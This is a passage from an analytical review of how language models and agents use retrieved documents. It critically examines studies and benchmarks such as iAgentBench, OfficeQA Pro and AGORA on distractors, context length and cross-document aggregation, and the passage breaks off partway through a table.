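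Adding random documents barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but adding passages that looked relevant lowered it by about 50 points. gpt-oss-120b scored nearly the same as Gemini on clean MuSiQue questions, but relevant-looking passages lowered its score by 21 points on MuSiQue and 5 on MultihopRAG. A high score on clean input is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer when some passages only look relevant.

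These figures measure failures to use evidence only if the supporting passages stayed in the input. Lee and colleagues describe adding distractors to the original tests, which implies that the passages stayed, but the researchers don't say so outright.

The headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is misleading for question answering. It is the relative fall in one small model's harmonic mean over all 11 tests, from 32.4 to 6.3. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and this model's lowest was on a customer-service task, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

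More convincingly, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of distractors from the effect of length by mixing different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length the same. The mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind did. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy also fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. The researchers infer that the models were mistaking similar passages for useful ones and spending effort on them.

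They also sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With look-alikes present, the longer answers were less accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a model may write more when it is already likely to answer wrongly.

### Length without distraction

A longer input can reduce accuracy even when the extra text contains nothing distracting. The best-known early result is from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which found that models used facts in the middle of a long input less reliably than facts at either end.

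In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tried to make the evidence as easy to find as possible. They put it in one block at the start of the input, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. The tasks included sums, mathematical word problems, multiple-choice questions and programming.

In a separate test, the models also had to copy out the evidence and the question exactly. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

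The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so it could process only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but with a large gap between their positions. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score fell by 19.6 to 50.0 points, depending on the task, and Mistral-7B's fell by 7.9 to 34.0. Du and colleagues connect the drop to earlier work suggesting that models become biased towards the positions they see most often in training.

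In one of their examples, a model appears to fail to combine facts. The problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model copied out all three facts and worked out that x2 was 100, but then said it couldn't find x3 because it didn't know x2. The example doesn't test integration across passages, because all the facts were in one short block.

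Commercial models of the time were mostly more robust. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 7.0 points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and improved by 6.2 on the word problems. Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its published results may contain an error, since they are identical for two tasks.

Du and colleagues then had Mistral recite the evidence and solve each word problem in a new, short prompt. For inputs with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The long input had evidently kept the model from solving many of the problems.

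The largest losses in this study, like Xia's, come from small, older models, so they are a poor guide to how much length alone hurts current models.

### What happens inside the model

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) examines how documents affect a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Yeh and Li compared the hidden states with and without documents at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

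The study tested three models on four sets of questions and sorted the documents into three kinds. Relevant documents contained the answer or partly supported it, distracting documents were on a similar topic but didn't help, and random documents came from searches for other questions.

Random documents changed the final hidden state a great deal, and the models usually abstained. In Llama 4, the states for random documents separated from the others by about layer 23. The states for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that look-alikes do more damage than random text, because a model seems to separate unrelated documents from relevant ones in much earlier layers than it separates misleading ones.

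Relevant documents, by contrast, changed the final state very little. In the later layers, the state moved back towards the one the model had without any document. Yeh and Li conclude that these layers favour what the model learned in training, and that relevant documents often fail to influence the model on the questions where it needs them most.

The models' answers give a reason to doubt the second part of this conclusion. Yeh and Li call a question hard for a model if the model answers it wrongly without documents. When given one relevant document, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 65.2% of its hard questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The document must have changed most of its answers to these questions, even though the hidden state barely moved. The comparison of hidden states may mainly show whether the model is about to answer or abstain, and miss the smaller differences that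 determine which answer it gives.

Yeh and Li also report that one relevant document largely preserves accuracy when other documents surround it, which is true of questions the models could already answer. Adding three distracting documents to the relevant one lowered accuracy on those questions by 0.9 to 8.7 points, depending on the model and the question set, and on hard questions by 8.1 to 23.9 points. Distractors therefore do the most harm when a model can't check them against what it already knows.

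Some of the remaining errors on hard questions may be failures of access, because a document counted as relevant even if it contained only part of the support for the answer.

### Which failures are failures to combine facts?

Most of the causes so far can make a model fail on a question that needs only one fact. In multi-hop questions, these failures are easy to mistake for poor integration. Suppose a model finds and extracts each fact correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and always combines them correctly. It will still get only about 73% of three-fact questions right, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

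Some studies give errors names that hide their possible causes. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that 87.3% of wrong answers to multi-hop science questions were "composition failures", meaning only that the evidence for the final answer was in the context at some step. The figure is 58.6% under a stricter rule that also requires the path to the answer to be visible. Both counts can include answers that went wrong because of a distractor or a misread value.

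*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examines each step of MuSiQue questions separately. For 30.7% of the steps, the retrieved text didn't include the gold passage. For another 27.3%, the system had the passage but still lacked the fact it needed, which the paper counts as an extraction failure. These failures occur before the system has the facts it needs to combine.

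Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate failures to notice facts from failures to combine them. They placed the needed facts at different positions among 18 documents and used instructions to direct five models' attention to particular positions. Accuracy fell to the level the models reached for the fact in the least visible position. Each fact's position mattered much more than the distance between the facts. Distance should have mattered more if the models had mainly struggled to connect facts, so they probably usually failed because they overlooked one.

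Models that reason step by step did much better in this study. Even in long, noisy inputs, they matched the scores that models reached with only the gold documents. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results on MuSiQue, which both studies used. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons step by step, but it lost 50 points in their tests. Their distractors may have been harder to reject, or their noisy inputs may have lacked some supporting passages. Running the same models on both sets of inputs would help settle this.

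To establish clearly that a model failed to integrate facts, a tester has to show that it can state each fact correctly from the same input but can't give the answer that follows from them together. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show this by itself.

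## What happens when the answer depends on how several themes connect?

Multi-hop questions test integration imperfectly, because a model can fail by overlooking one fact and can sometimes pass by matching a name. Cross-theme questions should be a better test, since the answer depends on how two sub-stories affect each other. Dammu and colleagues built iAgentBench from such questions and concluded that retrieval alone doesn't reliably resolve them. Their results support this conclusion for the models they tested, but don't show that the models had the evidence and failed to combine it.

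### Questions about a whole collection

The idea behind the benchmark comes from *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), which uses "sensemaking" for questions that require an understanding of an entire collection of documents. One example is a question about the key trends in how interdisciplinary research has influenced scientific discoveries over the past decade. No single passage contains the answer, and a search for passages that resemble the question will return a handful of examples that may not be typical.

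GraphRAG processes the whole collection in advance. A language model reads it in 600-token chunks and lists the people, organisations and other entities in each chunk and the relationships between them. The results form a graph, with entities as points and relationships as lines. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links to one another and few to the rest, and the model writes a summary of each community. To answer a question, the model writes partial answers from batches of summaries, rates the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and combines the most helpful ones.

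Edge and colleagues tested this on about 1 million tokens of podcast transcripts and about 1.7 million tokens of news articles. For each collection, a language model invented five types of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, making 125 questions. The questions had no reference answers, so another language model compared answers in pairs. In 72% to 83% of comparisons, it judged answers from the methods that covered the whole collection to be more comprehensive than those from ordinary RAG.

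Most of this advantage seems to come from access to all the evidence, not from the graph. One method without a graph produced its partial answers directly from the original text, and its answers contained about as many factual claims as GraphRAG's (31 to 34 on average, compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary RAG). The judge did slightly prefer some versions of GraphRAG, which also needed less text per question. The study didn't check whether the extra claims were true.

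Questions like these are still hard to score. *ReTAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes answering them as a significant challenge. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) had five language models compare answers head to head, which can show that one answer is preferable but not that it is right.

Dammu and colleagues also use themes, but on a smaller scale. Their questions concern only the pages a web search returns for a topic, which is roughly what a search agent would read. Each question has a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

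They also distinguish their questions from multi-hop chains. Dammu (2026) argues in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a dissertation with a longer account of the benchmark, that many multi-hop questions only require following a path from one document to the next. The question about Kelda Dairy in the invented Orsa Tunnel collection requires more, because the model also has to distinguish the dairy's stated reason for using trains from the rise in diesel prices.

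### How iAgentBench turns news into questions

Dammu and colleagues start with GDELT, which records the people, places and events in world news each day. They pair names with descriptions of events to produce candidate topics. They favour specific topics that appear in many places and over a longer period, and penalise those that come up nearly every day, because these tend to be too general. For each chosen topic, they run a web search and save the pages.

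A language model then turns the pages into a graph of claims. Each claim has the form $(s, r, o, ev)$, where $s$ is a subject, $r$ a relation written as a short statement, $o$ an object and $ev$ a pointer to the supporting text. The paper doesn't print a finished question, but the Orsa Tunnel documents can serve as an example. From the newspaper item, the model might extract a claim with Kelda Dairy as the subject, "moved its milk to trains because of the lorry ban in" as the relation and the tunnel as the object.

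The Leiden algorithm groups the entities, and each group counts as a theme. Here, one theme would contain the council, the engineer Marta Velin and the tunnel, and the other would contain the dairy, its lorries and the trains. For each theme, the model writes a card with a summary and a list of findings. A connector is a claim that links entities in two themes, such as the dairy's reason for switching to trains.

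A real topic can produce many themes, so the researchers give each theme $c$ an influence score:

$$I(c) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,z(\log(1+|c|)) + z(PR(c)) + z(BC(c)) + z(Ev(c))\,\big].$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of entities in the theme, and $Ev(c)$ is the number of pieces of text that support it. $PR(c)$ is its PageRank, which is high for themes with strong links to other well-connected themes. $BC(c)$ is its betweenness, which measures how often the theme lies on the shortest route between two other themes. The function $z$ puts the four quantities on a common scale.

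The top 30% of themes by influence, with a minimum of five, become core themes. The top 20% by betweenness, with a minimum of three, become bridge themes. A topic with 20 themes would have six core themes and four bridge themes. The researchers usually pair one core theme with one bridge theme, and keep the pair only if a connector links them.

A language model receives the two cards and the connectors and writes a one-sentence question with a short factual answer. It also records which findings and connectors the answer depends on. The questions follow five patterns: how or why something happened, how two developments are connected, what triggered a response, what followed from an event, and what condition or demand linked two developments.

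Three more language models then judge each question. Among other checks, they apply two removal tests:

- If all the findings from any one of the required themes were missing, would the question become unanswerable or clearly ambiguous?
- If all the connectors were missing, would it become unanswerable or clearly ambiguous?

To answer "What fault in the Orsa Tunnel put Kelda Dairy's milk on trains?", a model needs the findings about the tunnel, which describe the cracks in its lining. It also needs the connector, which is its only evidence that the tunnel had anything to do with the dairy's decision.

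### What the removal tests miss

The judges only imagine the removals. When Song and colleagues chose questions for WebDetective, they actually withheld each fact and checked that a model then failed. Dammu and colleagues instead ask the judges to predict what would happen, and decide by majority vote. A question can therefore pass even if one of the three judges thinks the connector is unnecessary. (A single judge can veto a question for missing evidence, for having more than one possible answer or for being trivia.)

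A question's wording can also reveal the connection. "What fault in the Orsa Tunnel put Kelda Dairy's milk on trains?" reveals that the tunnel was responsible, so a model that has read only the council notice could answer "cracks in the lining", the only fault the notice mentions. The answer would be harder to guess if the question were "What discovery led Kelda Dairy to move its milk to trains?", which doesn't mention the tunnel. But the judges also require every question to be clear and specific when read alone, which encourages the writer to name the people and events involved. The instructions suggest forms such as "How is X connected to Y?", which reveal that a connection exists.

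Some cross-theme questions may need only one article. Themes are groups of entities, and one long news article could describe both the tunnel inspection and the dairy's response to the closure. The question writer must use findings from at least two themes, but none of the checks requires those findings to come from different pages.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. The three judges see the findings and connectors that a language model extracted, not the original pages. If the model misread a page, all three could approve a wrong answer that matches the faulty finding. The paper reports no human check of the finished questions. By contrast, *XL-DocBench* (2026) follows an automatic removal check with human review. Its annotators inspected the source pages, corrected the marked evidence and confirmed that cross-document questions needed more than one PDF.

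### What retrieval and self-reflection added

Dammu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: iAgentBench, HotpotQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that its creators selected because GPT-4 models had trouble with them.

Each model answered in three settings: with no documents, with the first page of results from a search engine, and with those results plus Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its own attempt and tries again.

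The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each setting, in that order.

| Model | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | iAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 / 74.0 / 71.6 | 57.4 / 70.0 / 79.0 | 58.4 / 64.8 / 68.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4 / 65.7 / 82.6 | 45.6 / 53.7 / 75.8 | 35.6 / 53.2 / 62.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19.6 / 73.0 / 82.0 | 50.0 / 65.4 / 72.0 | 48.6 / 63.8 / 56.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.2 / 70.0 / 76.4 | 42.0 / 54.8 / 69.4 | 43.2 / 59.2 / 57.0 |

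Retrieval raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 50 points on SimpleQA but by only 6.4 on iAgentBench. Dammu and colleagues take contrasts like this as a sign that SimpleQA mainly tests access to evidence, while iAgentBench also tests integration.

Claude answered 58.4% of the iAgentBench questions correctly with no documents, slightly more than on HotpotQA. Scores this high without documents are surprising for a benchmark whose questions are supposed to depend on several pieces of evidence. The removal tests don't rule out that models can answer without the documents, because the judges are told to ignore outside knowledge. The models may have learned about the events in training, or the questions may have contained enough clues for a good guess.

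These scores also make gains in points hard to compare, because Claude could gain at most 76 points on SimpleQA and 41.6 on iAgentBench. A fairer measure is again the share of a model's original errors that disappeared. For Claude on iAgentBench, this is (0.648 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584), or about 15%. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share removed by retrieval, and the second is the share removed by retrieval and Reflexion together.

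| Model | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | iAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% / 63% | 30% / 51% | 15% / 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% / 79% | 15% / 56% | 27% / 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66% / 78% | 31% / 44% | 30% / 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% / 74% | 22% / 47% | 28% / 24% |

Retrieval removed 58% to 67% of the errors on SimpleQA, 15% to 31% on HotpotQA, and 15% to 30% on iAgentBench. If cross-theme questions were much harder to answer from retrieved pages than multi-hop questions, retrieval should have removed a smaller share of errors on iAgentBench than on HotpotQA, but the shares were almost the same.

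With retrieval, the four models' error rates averaged 39% on HotpotQA and 40% on iAgentBench, although according to Dammu's dissertation the gap remaining after retrieval is largest on iAgentBench. Gemma got more questions wrong on HotpotQA (45.2%) than on iAgentBench (40.8%). For Llama and Mistral, the two benchmarks differed by less than two points.

With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences could be due to chance. The share of errors removed is more uncertain. If the two settings are treated as independent samples, Claude's 15% on iAgentBench could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 29%.

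### What the Reflexion results suggest

The Reflexion results are better evidence that iAgentBench differs from HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, Reflexion improved all four models' accuracy by 6.6 to 22.1 points over retrieval. On iAgentBench, it raised Llama's score by 9.6 points and Claude's by 3.4, but lowered Mistral's by 7.4 and Gemma's by 2.2. The changes for Claude and Gemma could be due to chance, but those for Llama and Mistral are probably real.

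With Reflexion, the average error rate was 26% on HotpotQA and still 39% on iAgentBench. Dammu's explanation is that another attempt helps a model extract a fact or follow a chain, but also gives it another chance to combine themes wrongly.

According to the dissertation, the models used the same retrieved pages with and without Reflexion. If so, Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA can't come from new documents. Llama gained 22.1 points, so it must have first got at least that share of the questions wrong despite being able to answer them from the pages or from memory. This assumes the model received no hint about which of its answers were wrong, and the dissertation doesn't state what prompted a revision.

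The lack of a similar gain on iAgentBench is harder to interpret. If the first page of results didn't include the text linking two themes, the model could reread the pages without finding it. It might also abandon a correct guess because it found no support. The results would then be much the same even if the model was good at combining evidence. Dammu and colleagues don't report how often the retrieved pages contained all the supporting findings, so the remaining errors could come from failing to access the evidence, failing to use it, or both.

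Faulty questions would have a similar effect, since reflection won't lead a model to an answer that the sources don't support. The paper gives no human score, so it's unclear how many of the questions a careful reader could answer.

The comparison may also favour the older benchmarks. Dammu found that a live search can return pages containing a public benchmark's own questions and answers. If this happened on SimpleQA or HotpotQA, some of the gains there came from finding the published answers. Agents wouldn't have had this advantage on the newly written iAgentBench questions.

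### When several documents share a theme

Other benchmarks give conflicting signs about how much of the difficulty lies in finding evidence. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 12% to 14% of errors to retrieval, but its tasks also involve long calculations. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes most failures to missing evidence, and it includes the supplied-evidence test that iAgentBench lacks.

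AuthTrace has 2,099 questions about 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers, including Lu Xun and Xiao Hong. Each writer returned to the same concerns many times, so an essay can closely resemble the evidence without supporting the answer. Each question is labeled with the number of documents needed to answer it. One language model, GLM-5.1, wrote the answers, and another scored them from 0 to 3. Wu and colleagues convert these scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

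| Documents needed | Score with no documents | Score with ordinary RAG | Score with supplied evidence | Needed evidence that RAG retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.5 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 91.0% |
| Two | 16.4 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 54.9% |
| Three or more | 19.0 | 32.7 | 69.8 | 31.9% |

Ordinary RAG scored 40 points lower on questions that needed three or more documents than on questions that needed one. When the evidence was supplied, the difference was 12 points, so most of the extra difficulty came from finding the evidence. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 15, the overall score rose from 54.8 to 61.4, although a larger share of the passages was irrelevant.

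The 12-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much harder it is to use several documents than one, because the groups contain different questions, which may vary in difficulty for other reasons. Even with a single supplied document, the model fell 18 points short of a perfect score, so many of the points it lost on the multi-document questions may have nothing to do with combining documents.

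Wu and colleagues also found that in 86% of ordinary RAG's failures, the system had retrieved less than half of the needed evidence. But they count an answer as a failure only if it scores below 33 out of 100. The possible scores are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, so only answers that earned no credit count as failures. A model that used two of three essays and ignored the third would probably earn partial credit, so its mistake wouldn't be counted. The 86% figure therefore excludes many of the errors that poor integration would be likely to cause.

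AuthTrace also can't show how well models handle connections between themes, because its multi-document questions draw on groups of essays about the same theme. A model has to gather and combine related points, but it doesn't have to find a stated link between two different stories.

### A supplied-evidence test for iAgentBench

The data that Dammu and colleagues release with each question would make this test possible. It includes the required findings and connectors, pointers to the supporting text, the retrieved pages and the judges' decisions. Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports a supplied-evidence run, and nobody else seems to have published one.

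The simplest version would give a model the original text behind the required findings and connectors, not the theme cards, because the cards already state the extracted facts. In DocScope, models gained far more from written-out facts than from having only the right pages. Testing the cards separately would show how much of the difficulty comes from extraction.

With ordinary retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 35.2% of the iAgentBench questions wrong. If it got only 5% wrong when given the supporting text, most of its original errors would have come from missing evidence or failing to find the relevant text in the search results. If it still got 30% wrong, the main causes would be misread facts, poor integration or faulty questions. People could identify faulty questions by answering a sample from the same text. For the other questions, asking the model for each fact separately would show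 which errors came from failing to combine the facts.

The tester could also withhold the text for one theme or for the connectors, which the judges only imagined doing. Accuracy should then fall to about the level the model reaches with no documents. If accuracy stayed high without the connectors, the questions wouldn't be testing whether the model can use the link between themes, even if the judges had decided otherwise.

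## Which calculations and comparisons across many documents still fail?

A cross-theme question has a short answer that can be found in the sources, but for other questions no passage states the answer. An analyst might want to know how many of a council's notices closed a road, or how quickly a government's tax receipts grew over 14 years. The model has to collect the items, decide which ones qualify, and then count them, compare them or put them into a formula.

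Agents tested in 2026 still got many questions wrong when the answer required calculations or comparisons across many documents, sometimes even when they had the right pages. They missed items, copied the wrong figure, or applied the wrong definition or formula. They seldom made mistakes in addition, because they can run code.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the council that closed the Orsa Tunnel issued 20 notices last year, and the question is how many of them closed a road or tunnel to lorries. The model has all 20 notices in its context and judges each one correctly 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it judges all 20 correctly is

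$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

An agent that judges each notice correctly 98% of the time will make at least one mistake on about a third of questions that involve 20 notices, if its errors are independent. To judge all 20 correctly 95% of the time, it would need to be right about each notice 99.7% of the time. If it also has to find the notices, and finds each one 98% of the time, its chance of finding and correctly judging all 20 falls to about 45%.

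Some mistakes don't change the answer. If ten of the notices are closures, wrongly including one and wrongly leaving out another still gives a total of ten. Allowing for this raises the chance of a correct count from 67% to about 70%. The answer to which of two years had more closures might still be right after several mistakes, but a single wrong digit changes a sum.

Mistakes also tend to occur together. In the extreme case, a model misunderstands the question on 2% of its attempts, gets every notice wrong on those attempts and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 98% of the notices right, but now it also answers 98% of the questions correctly. The 67% figure therefore shows how quickly errors can accumulate, but doesn't predict the score on any particular benchmark.

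### A century of Treasury tables

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, a series of financial reports that began in 1939. The collection has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers, and the issues before 1996 are scans of printed pages.

To answer one question, the agent has to find the inflation-adjusted difference between US defence spending in 1940 and in 1953. This requires adding up 24 monthly figures from two bulletins and looking up a price index on the web. If the agent read each monthly figure correctly 98% of the time, it would get all 24 right about 62% of the time. The main scores allow no margin of error, so 543.1 million is marked wrong if the correct answer is 543 million.

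The researchers, who work at the software company Databricks, gave three agents either the whole collection or only the pages needed for each question. They supplied the material either as PDFs or as output from Databricks' own parser, which converts page images into text and tables.

| Agent's model | Whole collection, PDF | Whole collection, parsed | Exact pages, PDF | Exact pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
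| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 34.1% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 59.7% |

Supplying the exact pages raised the agents' average score by 17.5 points, and parsing the whole collection raised it by 12.5. With both, the agents made 39% fewer errors but still got about 40% of the questions wrong. By comparison, supplying the documents removed 90% of GPT-4.1's errors on BrowseComp-Plus.

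The exact-page condition mostly controls access. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, a post about the benchmark's successor, 21.8% of the original questions also need information from elsewhere, such as a price index. The agents had to find this information on the web in every condition.

A figure on a supplied page can also be corrupted before the model reads it. All the agents ran text-recognition software on the PDFs instead of using their models' own ability to read them, and the output sometimes contained misread digits or misaligned columns. These are access failures, because the correct figure never enters the context.

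Better text therefore improves access, and it may also make searching easier. The parser raised the average by 8.0 points when the agents had the exact pages, compared with 12.5 when they had to search. (The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 16.1%, matches the exact-page results. For the whole collection, the average relative gain is about 44%.)

Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as sample variance instead of population variance. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column. The Treasury often revised its figures in later issues, and agents frequently settled on the first plausible version, even when told to use the latest.

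Many of these errors, such as using the wrong variance formula, would also spoil a calculation on a single table, so they aren't failures of cross-document integration.

People find this work hard too. Three annotators tried 30 questions from a larger set that includes easier ones. Given the exact pages as PDFs, they averaged 51.1%, compared with 71.1% for the agents. The annotators' most common mistake was picking a figure subtly different from the one they needed, such as total public debt securities when the question concerned only interest-bearing debt.

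The scores are also for a deliberately hard set of questions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues started with 246 questions and removed the 113 that two earlier agents had both answered correctly.

### Newer agents and a second benchmark

Scores on the original questions have since risen. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (May 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass 50% as an agent on this benchmark. Agents given parsed text had already passed 50%, so the record presumably applies to the original PDFs. Databricks saw the largest gains on tasks that required reading old and scanned documents.

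The announcement also reports 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4's accuracy was 36.1%, GPT-5.5's would be about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 50%. A 46% relative increase in accuracy would give about 53%, so the announcement may have mislabeled an increase in accuracy as a reduction in errors.

*StagedWorkspace* (2026) gives a reason to keep the original files alongside parsed text. In its agent set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.9% with both, 55.6% with only the original files, 52.6% with only Databricks' parsed text, and 54.9% with only text from another parser. Having both may help because the agent can search the text and check doubtful figures against the original. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

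The successor, OfficeQA Pro V2, has 90 questions about a different Treasury collection of about 120,000 pages dating back to 1793. Answering them takes an average of 6.7 source documents per question, compared with about two in the original. One of the hardest questions requires a forecast based on eight years of spending by five agencies, or at least 40 values. An agent that got each value right 98% of the time would get all 40 right about 45% of the time.

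Databricks tested four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in their makers' standard agent software, where they averaged 37.5%. They averaged 52.8% in Databricks' own agent, Genie, whose best score was 60%. The winning agent in a competition between academic teams reached 63.3%.

In the standard software, Claude Fable 5 repeatedly tried to parse large numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per attempt. Genie raised the model's accuracy by 14.4 points at roughly a ninth of the cost. So the software around a model matters a great deal, although these results come from the company that sells Genie. Genie also includes a parser and other changes, and the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped.

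The post doesn't report results for agents given the exact pages, so the remaining errors could come from search, reading or calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so current agents may score higher than 63.3%.

### Choosing which files to inspect

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have the same trouble with other kinds of workplace documents. Each of its 362 questions has a single number as its answer. The 9,664 files include official reports and statistical yearbooks, divided into eight collections by field. The researchers converted the files to plain text beforehand.

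Each agent received the right collection but had to find the relevant files, so the test only partly controlled access to evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 54.7%. When the researchers merged all the collections into one, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%. The merged collection still contained the evidence, so the drop of about 16 points came from the extra irrelevant material GPT-5.5 had to search.

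For nearly all the models, the most common failures were skipping a required document, taking the wrong value from the right file, and ignoring a stated requirement. On one question about growth, some models answered 151% instead of 51% because they didn't subtract 1 from the growth factor before converting it to a percentage. GPT-5.5, the only model to get it right, wrote a program that kept track of the table's headings, left out incomplete years and calculated the growth.

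GPT-5.5 also ran out of time, turns, context or other resources on 24.6% of all questions, which is more than half the number it got wrong. Each attempt had a limit of 200 turns and one hour, so some of its errors may be due more to these limits than to an inability to do the calculation. The best score Guo and colleagues obtained with other agent software was 68.3%.

People did much better than the models here, unlike on the Treasury questions. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5% and the best model 60.0%, though the sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. These researchers had plain text and a fast text search, while the Treasury annotators worked from PDFs, which may partly explain the opposite results.

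As with the Treasury questions, the researchers removed the easier questions, in this case those that three models had all solved. Two other models then answered 92% and 95% of a sample of 102 discarded questions correctly. Current models can therefore do many calculations of this kind, and the 59.4% applies only to the harder questions.

Scores are far lower on DeepSynth, a set of 120 tasks drawing on data from 67 countries. In one example from *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a travel agency in Singapore wants to know which countries outside South-East Asia's ASEAN group had recovered to at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers by 2023, and whether people mainly came for business or tourism. The language-model agent has to check every eligible country, because leaving one out can make the list wrong.

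Counting and comparing make up about a third of the operations in the benchmark, and ranking and trend detection about a fifth each. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 2025, got every value right on only three of the 120 tasks. It scored 8.97 out of 100 on F1, which gives credit for each correct value, and 17.5% with a language-model judge that accepted different wording and small numerical differences.

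Paul and colleagues report that agents often went to the wrong sources, combined information wrongly or made up answers, and did especially badly on data about Africa. But the agents searched the open web, so the benchmark didn't control which evidence they had, and we can't tell from its scores how many tasks they would have completed with the right tables.

The researchers also suggest that missing information is the main obstacle, because without web tools, reasoning models did little better than other models. This is weak evidence, since hardly any model could answer without the data. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, also had no web tools, so the low scores are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

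MADQA, the benchmark in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, has 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs, but most require little aggregation. About 83% need only one page, and 9% need more than one document. One of the multi-document questions asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. No single report covers the whole period, so the agent has to find two reports and add figures from both.

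The best agents were as accurate as human searchers but answered largely different questions correctly. They relied on many searches and got stuck in unproductive loops. Their performance was nearly 20% below that achieved when the evidence was supplied. Because so few questions need several pages, this gap probably comes more from trouble finding evidence than from trouble calculating with it. The researchers also reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that no model could answer at the time, which may explain part of the gap.

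### Counting with everything in context

Putting all the material in the context removes the need to search. *Oolong* (2025) does this to test aggregation, which means drawing a conclusion from information spread across a long text. On its synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 out of 100 with 8,000 tokens of text to 62.4 with 128,000. GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4. On the questions about real text, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57.9 and GPT-5 averaged 47.0.

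Longer texts of this kind usually have more items to classify or count, so the fall isn't only an effect of length. If 16 times as much text contained 16 times as many items, and any one independent mistake spoiled an answer, Gemini's score would have fallen to about 22. It fell less than that, so some mistakes must be harmless or related to one another. Newer models may do better, since both models tested here date from 2025.

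*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where the loss occurs. It has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete online discussions, whose median length is about 73,000 tokens. In the standard test, the model receives the whole discussion, including which comment replies to which. Each question concerns a single discussion, but the evidence may be spread across comments by many people.

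In one discussion about an unpopular redesign of Apple's macOS, a commenter proposes crowdfunding a critical billboard in Cupertino, Apple's home city, and gets ten direct replies. The question is how many replies endorse the idea, how many push back and how many change the subject. The correct answer is five, three and two. The wrong options include "four, four and two" and "six, two and two", so misreading a single joke or rhetorical question can lead to a wrong answer.

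To find out which part of this work causes the errors, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the relevant part of the discussion, a correct label for each comment, or both, on 510 questions. A label classifies a comment under the question's criterion, for example as an endorsement of the billboard.

| Help given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the whole discussion, with step-by-step reasoning) | 63.1% |
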